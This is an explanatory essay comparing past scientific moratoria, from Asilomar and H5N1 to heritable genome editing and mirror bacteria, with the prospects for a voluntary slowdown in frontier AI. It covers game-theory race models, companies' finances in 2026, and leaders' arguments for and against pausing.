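In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg was sceptical but consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold. In 1973 new methods made it far easier to combine DNA from different species, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the danger.

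The Academy's committee, led by Berg, called for a moratorium in July 1974. According to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, its letter asked scientists to defer giving bacteria resistance genes of a type they did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Other work could continue. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists protested and nobody had the power to enforce it.

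The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and recommended that research resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside, as the National Library of Medicine explains in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The NIH funded the vast majority of the work, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Within a few years, experience had shown that the dangers were small, and the NIH loosened the rules.

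Scientists complied less fully with the guidelines than with the moratorium. Yi notes that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during a race to clone the insulin gene. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that companies were free to ignore the guidelines but followed them more rigorously than most universities did.

### Influenza, 2012 to 2026

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus did not pass between people, but it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Amid a public outcry, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 (CIDRAP News, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*). The pause covered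 any work that made H5N1 spread more easily among mammals and any experiments with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

The researchers extended the pause, and it lasted a year. One team may have broken it. The team, in Harbin, China, published work on 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu, but said it had finished the experiments before the moratorium began, CIDRAP News reported.

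In January 2013, 40 scientists declared the pause over for countries that had dealt with the safety questions. The United States had not yet finished its rules, so Kawaoka had to wait. Fouchier planned to restart his work within weeks, except for the part funded by the NIH. In CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. In an editorial, *Nature* also regretted the lack of such an assessment. A year had given the researchers enough time to explain their work, but they had decided for themselves when they had explained it sufficiently.

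The government imposed the next pause after American federal laboratories reported in 2014 that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials expected a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three years, until the NIH lifted it in December 2017 and case-by-case review replaced it. Epstein points out that neither this policy nor its successors up to 2024 covered privately funded work.

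President Trump cut off funding again in May 2025, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced a ban on federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in July 2026. A voluntary 60-day pause had become a government funding ban 14 years later. This is a precedent for companies that fear a temporary limit on AI would become permanent, though the ban took a new administration and a pandemic that many people blamed on a laboratory.

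### Heritable genome editing since 2015

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which spread through laboratories after 2012, made it practical to alter human embryos in ways that any resulting child could pass on. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. They supported continued laboratory research. The statement set no end date and was not legally binding, although many countries had laws against the practice and Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

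Despite calls for restraint, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The announcement came on the eve of a second summit in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, but none had made them public. He could also cite a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which said that clinical trials might be permissible one day under strict conditions.

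Other scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for implanting edited embryos. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a formal global moratorium on the practice in 2019, and China later made it a crime. The organisers of a third summit on genome editing, in London in 2023, still called it unacceptable. The norm survived its most public violation, probably because the violation brought He Jiankui nothing that anyone else wanted. Commercial interest has grown since then. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

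### Mirror bacteria since 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, which could then cause disease in people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

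Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life had worked towards it themselves. As recently as 2019, at a workshop on what the US National Science Foundation should fund, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists picked mirror bacteria as a compelling idea, according to the magazine feature *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. After the warning, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to make mirror organisms, and a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, ECOticias reported. The scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make the bacteria, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist.

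The restraint was still holding in 2026, when the National Academies published *Mirror Image Biology*, the proceedings of a workshop on the risks and possible rules. Scientists have given up little so far. Some think mirror life is more than ten years away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, so nobody could break the pledge yet. Limits on the earlier steps are harder to agree on, because mirror-image molecules might make useful drugs. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post on the debate, describes scientists disagreeing over where to draw the red lines. Mirror bacteria are the only one of the five cases in which scientists called a halt well before the capability existed, which is what people who want to stop AI short of superintelligence are asking for.

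### Technologies that left little trace

These cases are famous partly because scientists argued about them in public. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has looked for less visible ones. He counted about 160 candidates for his list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many need much more analysis.

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Maas describes technologies that states abandoned or never built. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons even though a proposed treaty against them had failed. Edward Teller designed a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built. The Soviet Union dropped an early form of the internet, and in the 1990s the American military research agency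 DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines.

Maas warns that people easily miss such cases, because weapons that nobody built are barely recorded, while arms races are well remembered. When a state drops a technology because of its risks, later observers may assume that it would never have worked. They can just as easily mistake a technical or commercial failure for restraint. Maas lists electric cars, which he says lost their early share of the American market because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time explain the loss at least as well. Cost and infighting account for several other entries, so not all 160 candidates were decisions to be careful.

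He concluded that states and companies have found it easiest to give up a technology when developing it was slow and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI. The public has since become more hostile to the pace of AI development, but AI companies now have far more to sell at each step than they did in 2022.

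### How AI compares

The table compares the five cases with frontier AI. Several entries are rough judgements, especially those on visibility.

| Case | Capable groups | Source of funds | Commercial stake | Equipment needed | Visibility of violations | Clarity of the forbidden act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–40 | Two at first, soon more | Universities and research institutes | Hopes of nuclear power | Strong radioactive source, rare skill | High: the act was publishing | High |
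| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Small field, growing fast | Mostly NIH in the US | Small, but a patent was on the way | Ordinary laboratory | Low until publication | High: named experiments |
| Influenza, 2012–17 | A few dozen researchers at most | Largely public | Little | High-containment laboratory | Low until publication | Medium: results are hard to predict |
| Heritable editing, from 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Public and private | Small, growing | Fertility clinic and cheap reagents | Low until a birth | High: starting a pregnancy |
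| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | None yet | Public and charitable | Small for bacteria, larger for mirror molecules | Years of new research | Untested | High for the organism, disputed for earlier steps |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A handful of leaders, many followers | Mostly private | Enormous | Data centres full of advanced chips | Higher for large training runs, low for new methods | Low: many kinds of work raise capability |

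AI differs most from other sciences in how much money companies have at stake and how hard it is to define what would be forbidden. Biologists have had a milder version of the definition problem with "gain-of-function", a phrase that is less vague than "more capable AI" but can still mean any new or enhanced property in an organism. Epstein describes how the phrase muddled American policy for a decade.

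### What made Asilomar work

People who want scientists to regulate themselves have cited Asilomar for half a century, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at the same site. The usual explanation for Asilomar's success is that the NIH controlled research funding. That explains why scientists followed the 1976 guidelines, but not why they observed the earlier moratorium, which Grace notes had full compliance without enforcement. Other factors must have mattered more at that stage.

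Scientists gave up little under the moratorium. It covered a few kinds of experiment for a few months, and a conference was already planned to decide what came next. The committee kept its list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. AI companies could copy the short duration and the fixed date for a decision, but not easily the short list, because a limit that leaves most AI research alone might hardly slow it.

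The warning also came from scientists who stood to lose by it. Berg had stopped his own experiment, and he later said the public trusted the researchers because they had raised the alarm before anyone raised it against them. Similarly, AI company employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, although most of them had not stopped any work. Still, the biologists were not free of bias. Pollack told Grace that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had concerned his own work.

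Fear of lawsuits and legislation also helped. On the last night of the conference, a law professor described what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone, and many attendees wanted to write their own rules before Congress did. AI companies also face lawsuits and bills in Congress, so they have much the same motive.

The biologists could also continue their research by using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, which reduced the risk to a level most of them accepted. AI developers have no containment that reliable, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

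Money is the largest difference, though the biologists had more commercial interests than the usual account suggests. In November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had invented. Both men had signed Berg's letter. Most researchers did not know about the application until after Asilomar. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and Yi argues that commercial races soon pushed the safety debate aside. Agreement would probably have been much harder if the meeting had taken place three years later. In 2004, Berg doubted that the model would work for disputes full of "economic self-interest" and conflicting values. He was thinking of stem cells and modified crops, but the description fits AI even better.

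Finally, recombinant DNA turned out to be safe, so the moratorium did not have to last, and we don't know whether it could have. Asilomar is good evidence that competing researchers will stop briefly while they work out how to continue, but little evidence that they would stop for the many years Lifland expects safe AI to require.

### Few developers and scarce chips

In some respects, AI research is easier to limit than embryo editing. Only a handful of companies can train the largest models, fewer than the laboratories and clinics that could edit an embryo. Those companies also depend on advanced chips, most of which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic and some cheap reagents, whereas a frontier developer needs a supply of chips that other companies and several governments could cut off. Those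 companies and governments therefore have a power over AI somewhat like the NIH's power over biologists.

Chip suppliers are only partly comparable to the NIH. The NIH lost nothing when it refused a grant, but a chip maker that refuses an order loses the sale, so governments would probably have to block the orders. A company can also use the chips it already owns to serve customers one day and do research the next. And as methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level, so suppliers' control over any particular capability weakens with time.

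Having few developers does not guarantee agreement either. When Szilard made his appeal in 1939, only two groups were doing the crucial experiment, one in Paris and one at Columbia. Both thought laboratories everywhere were close behind, and the French saw no reason to trust the people asking them to wait. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Fermi did write to Joliot, two days after Szilard, but he described his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy.

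## Why do companies keep going when their leaders want to slow down?

Joliot published in 1939 partly because he expected somebody else to publish first. Leaders of AI companies explain their own behaviour in much the same way. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company that slows alone risks losing.

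The term comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. If the description is right, companies will race even when all their leaders would rather not, and goodwill will not help. But in a closely related game, the stag hunt, the same leaders have good reason to hold back as long as they expect the others to do the same.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

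Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. In the table, the first entry in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. T is the payoff to a company that races while the other restrains itself.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **A races** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T, the payoff for racing while the other company holds back, is 4, the two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. If company B holds back, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

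If T is 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each company does best by doing whatever the other does. If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability p, A's average payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so restraint is better when p is above one half. A leader in a stag hunt therefore needs only a good reason to trust the other company. Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where restraint requires a change in the payoffs, such as a fine for racing.

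A belief that winning could be catastrophic can turn the first game into the second. If winning safely is worth 4, and the winner has a probability q of causing a catastrophe worth 0, no worse than losing the race, then racing alone is worth 4(1 − q) on average. This falls below 3 once q passes 25 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 2. If a leader considers a catastrophe far worse than losing, at −16, a risk of just over 5 per cent is enough to bring the value of racing alone below 3.

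Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, work out where the line falls between the two games. They model two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most tasks. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If one hurries and the other does not, the careful one still comes first with probability x. Hurrying imposes an expected cost c on both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

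(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game, much like the stag hunt, if the left side is smaller than c. For instance, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and the careful country wins a quarter of the time, the left side is 2, and mutual restraint is stable once the shared cost exceeds that.

A second version of the RAND model adds the returns that each side earns before AGI arrives, which matter even more to companies than to countries. Let F be what a side earns per round by hurrying alone, C what it earns when both are careful, and p the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If both sides must stick to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is stable only when

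c > (0.5 − x)(A − B) + (F − C) × p/(1 − p).

Suppose AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round. For every extra dollar a company earns per round by hurrying, the danger, measured in dollars, must be nine dollars greater before restraint is worthwhile. A company that earns more from each new model has a reason to race even if it doesn't care about reaching AGI first. That reason is strongest when AGI seems far away, because the company can expect to collect the extra earnings for more rounds.

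### How a race wears down safety

Companies in a race can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

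A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that team. Teams with an enmity of 0 do not mind who wins, while those with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

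The leader stops at 0.4 because any higher safety level would give the second team a reason to overtake. At 0.4, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to win, for a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by losing. A leader who wants to be more careful therefore needs a longer lead or a friendlier rival. Doubling the lead to 0.4, or halving the enmity to 0.25, would cut the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

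Armstrong and colleagues also compared races with different numbers of teams and amounts of information. Their formulas give the following average risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.3.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 70% | 87% | 80% |
| Five teams | 88% | 92% | 90% |

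Extra teams make every race in the table more dangerous. In the model, they lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then more likely to be capable enough to take precautions and still win. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, since a team that does not know it is in a close race has less reason to skimp on precautions. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters.

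The model leaves out most of what a slowdown would involve. No team can stop, wait for safety research or make an agreement, and nobody earns anything before the finish. All the teams feel the same enmity, and the model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Abraham and colleagues add that it doesn't explain why anyone invests in the race. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model is useful for showing that a company may take risks it dislikes because its lead is short, and would take fewer if the lead were longer.

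Armstrong's finding about information carries over least well, because the teams it describes can use information only to compete, while companies that are trying to pace themselves can also use it to check on one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. If the companies can hide new models for a while before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

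### Carlsmith's case that AI is not a prisoner's dilemma

In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that people are too quick to assume the worse of the two games. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and if humanity survives, your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and if humanity survives, the rival leads. When the rival is rushing, your country does better by rushing too, because winning lowers the risk of extinction and puts your country in the lead if humanity survives.

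Carlsmith then supposes that if neither side rushes, the risk of extinction falls to 10 per cent and the resulting world order is a compromise between the two sides' preferences. Rushing while the rival holds back would then add 40 percentage points to that risk. We can assign a value of 1 to a world that your side leads, v to one that the rival leads, 0 to extinction and the midpoint, (1 + v)/2, to the compromise. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Restraint is better whenever v is above one ninth, so only someone who thought a rival's victory almost as bad as extinction would choose to rush.

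The result of such a game depends on what the players expect of each other, and Carlsmith warns that these expectations can be self-fulfilling. Leaders who announce that their rivals will obviously race give those rivals a reason to do so. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that people at the companies generally do not believe it is possible to stop, and that they are mistaken. He also mentioned other motives, namely the desire for a great deal of money and, for some, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

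Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that danger no longer restrains anyone once a race is under way. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous AI anyway, a company faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it waits, so only the advantage of being first affects its decision. Tan expects that even smaller disasters along the way would not change this, but thinks two remedies could: making developers pay for harm from unsafe AI, and obliging the winner to share its gains.

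Tan and Carlsmith agree about what to do against a rival who is certain to race, but only Tan assumes that the rival is certain to race. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. Both assumptions look too strong for companies. Several of them sell frontier models at the same time, and their chief executives have said in public that they would be willing to slow down together.

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that care only about profit and want to avoid a disaster only because it would end their profits for good. When the risk of disaster is low, they race. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable. At levels in between, racing and pacing are both stable, and the result depends on what each company expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a company with a slight lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing.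 The leader's discounted profits are 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but a company that cares only about profit would keep racing to avoid it. Both companies would have earned more if both had paced.

Carlsmith concedes that reality may be worse than either game, because at least one player may not believe in the danger. That player would race whatever the others did and would not even want a joint slowdown. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrate this. In any single round, two reckless players each get 2 and two careful players each get 1. Over the whole race, two players who are always careful can expect 59 each, while two who are always reckless can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Caution is therefore better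 for both only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent. If one chief executive puts the risk at 5 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent, only the second would see any need for an agreement.

The main conclusion of that experiment, also stated in its title, is that falling behind makes players less safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem in a model of two states. If both states fear losing control of AI enough, it is in each one's interest to pause. But under some conditions only the leader has reason to pause, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake a careful opponent. The companies most willing to talk about pacing in 2026 were also among those furthest ahead.

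### What stops four worried people from making a deal?

If AI is more like a stag hunt, a small group of leaders who trusted one another could achieve a lot by talking. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) pointed out in April that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said AI posed a huge risk, and asked what exactly the difficulty was. If such rich, powerful and clever people agreed to pause, she asked, could they really not persuade the others they needed or work out how to enforce the pause? She asked the same about China's leader, whom they could presumably call.

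Most of these leaders probably keep going because they lack the power to slow their companies on their own. Hassabis runs a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and depends on its approval. Altman and Amodei depend on investors, boards and staff who joined companies that were growing fast. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, pressure from investors and nearly all of the employees brought him back within days. That episode could also support Grace's view, because it suggests that staff who wanted a slowdown could protect a chief executive who ordered one. But fewer than one in ten employees at each of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for the option to slow down.

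The four leaders also have little reason to trust each other. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and later sued it, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. A leader who thinks that a rival would break a promise, or that the rival's AI would be especially dangerous, will want proof of compliance before giving up a lead, and friendly phone calls cannot provide it. An agreement among the four would not be enough either, because Meta and the leading Chinese developers would have to join or lag too far behind to matter.

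There is also a selection effect, because people who thought the risk was too great were unlikely to found or run an AI company. The people who lead these companies are more likely to believe that their own methods will work. They may sincerely describe AI as dangerous while expecting their own version to turn out well. They think their own risk is much lower than the 50 per cent in Carlsmith's example.

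Part of the difficulty eased sooner than many expected. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay that Quartz summarised as saying the prize was so great that nobody in the race could be trusted to slow it down. By September he was proposing to do so, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Altman suggested that the companies might be close to announcing a pact, Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Grace was right that talking was not the hard part. A chief executive can easily agree in principle, and following through becomes hard only when the company has to delay something that its investors have already paid for.

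### The money behind the race

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and includes some items unrelated to AI. The AI boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses generate.

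These commitments make delay expensive, because a company owes the rent on a data centre whether or not it trains a new model there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from the same large companies, so they have contracts to pay too. The contracts require payment, not research, so a developer could train less and use the chips to serve more customers with its existing models. But nobody signs a 30-year lease on the strength of this year's models alone, and investors are counting on revenue from later ones. A chief executive might therefore be able to afford a slower schedule but find a long pause very hard to finance.

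Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. With that much cash, the company can survive a delayed product. But Amodei now answers to many more shareholders, who can sell at any moment, and staff can see their own shares fall on the day he announces a delay. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models.

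Anthropic's legal form protects Amodei to some extent. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that this might lead some investors to value the shares less, but there was little sign that it did. In June, days after filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The company was then worth $965 billion, according to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, and its value rose by about 80 per cent over the next five months. Investors may have accepted the possibility of a slowdown, but it is just as likely that they did not expect one, or thought that a limit on every company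 would benefit the leading one.

In September Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and that, given everything happening with safety, this would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so. He told Fortune that the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. While OpenAI stays private, he does not have to answer for a daily share price, but its investors still expect a return. Safety may not have been his only reason. Ma recalls that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, after shares in Musk's SpaceX jumped and then tumbled following their debut. But if Anthropic can raise $81 billion in a day and OpenAI, still private, cannot, OpenAI has less money to fall back on if it slows down.

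Then AI shares fell. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite, an American share index, dropped 5.5 per cent and ended about 12 per cent below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Reuters attributed the fall on 5 November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction (2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). Anthropic did better than most, and on 4 December its shares stood about 45 per cent above the offer price (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*).

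A falling market could slow AI development, because companies that cannot borrow cheaply build fewer data centres, but it would not make voluntary restraint easier. Investors who have begun to doubt that AI will be profitable want to see revenue soon, and a chief executive who delays a model gives them another reason to sell. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that care more about distant profits are more likely to pace themselves, but nervous investors push companies to focus on the near term. Axios estimated in July that about 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so a government that supported a slowdown would also risk being blamed for a crash.

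### Sincere reasons to continue, and the objections

Money does not explain everything, since some leaders would give reasons for continuing even if their companies had no investors.

**Delay could lead to preventable deaths.** Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. If he is right about the benefits, every year of delay means deaths that AI would have prevented.

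In 2026, Bostrom made a version of this argument that counts only the interests of people now alive. As Carlsmith summarises it, a delay of perhaps a few years at most is worthwhile once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, but a decade or more is not. This can be true even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99 per cent, because the value of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls during the delay.

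Carlsmith replies that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. Even if safe superintelligence would end all those deaths, a year's delay is worth it to the average living person if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone concerned with the survival of civilisation would instead compare the reduction in AI risk with the risk of other existential disasters during the delay, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, so an even smaller gain in safety would justify waiting.

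He thinks safety researchers could easily beat both figures for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The medical argument therefore limits how long a slowdown should last but does not rule one out, and Amodei himself now wants an extra year or two. The argument also depends on large assumptions about what superintelligence could do for people's health, and it leaves out what doctors and scientists could still do with existing models during a slowdown. By Carlsmith's figures, supporters of a pause who demand near-certainty before development resumes may keep waiting long after the extra safety has stopped being worth the deaths. The calculation would also change if the world became more dangerous in the meantime, for example because weaker AI helped people make biological weapons.

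**A less careful company would take the lead.** If someone is going to build powerful AI, it seems better that a responsible developer builds it first. Amodei has also long argued that if careful companies do not build it, authoritarian governments will. In Carlsmith's example, the argument is good when a rival is certain to rush, because competing then lowers the risk of extinction from 60 to 50 per cent. But mutual restraint would lower it to 10 per cent, so a company that relies on the argument too early may give up a larger reduction in risk for a smaller one.

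Every company can also tell itself that it will be more careful than its rivals. The founders of OpenAI wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. Each new company may well have been more careful than the last, but each also added a competitor, which in most versions of Armstrong's model increases the risk for everyone. In the model, even a careful company cuts corners to stay in front when its lead is short and its rival is hostile.

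**A leader can raise other companies' standards.** Amodei calls this the "race to the top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving competitors a selfish reason to copy them, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. In recruitment, for example, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done it, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

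The mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators is one way to test it. Anthropic made the promise alone in September, and by November a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the evidence for the wider claim comes mainly from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in believing it. He admits that the strategy works better for the company in front and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. That acceleration could do more harm than better habits do good, and nobody has measured either effect.

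The race to the top works best for practices that a company can adopt without losing its position. Publishing a safety method or giving an evaluator access sets a company back much less than delaying a model, and may even attract staff. But a company that slows down for long enough will lose its lead, and with it much of the influence that was supposed to make others follow. Amodei seems to accept this, since his plan leaves decisions about evaluators to each company but asks the industry and governments to set the pace together.

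## What happens when one company slows down alone?

AI companies have held back on their own several times since 2019. At first they only delayed the release of finished models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed some of their training, which is closer to what supporters of a slowdown want. How much a company achieves by holding back depends on how far ahead it is and what its rivals do in the meantime.

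### Early delays and promises

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave up little by delaying, since it had no product to sell, and others soon caught up. In August two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model, and Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large. OpenAI also continued its research, and in May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

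OpenAI had already made a much bigger promise in its charter of April 2018. The charter says that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. To do so, it would have to declare that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and only OpenAI can make that judgement. Karpf and others thought Anthropic was winning the race in 2026, but OpenAI continued to compete.

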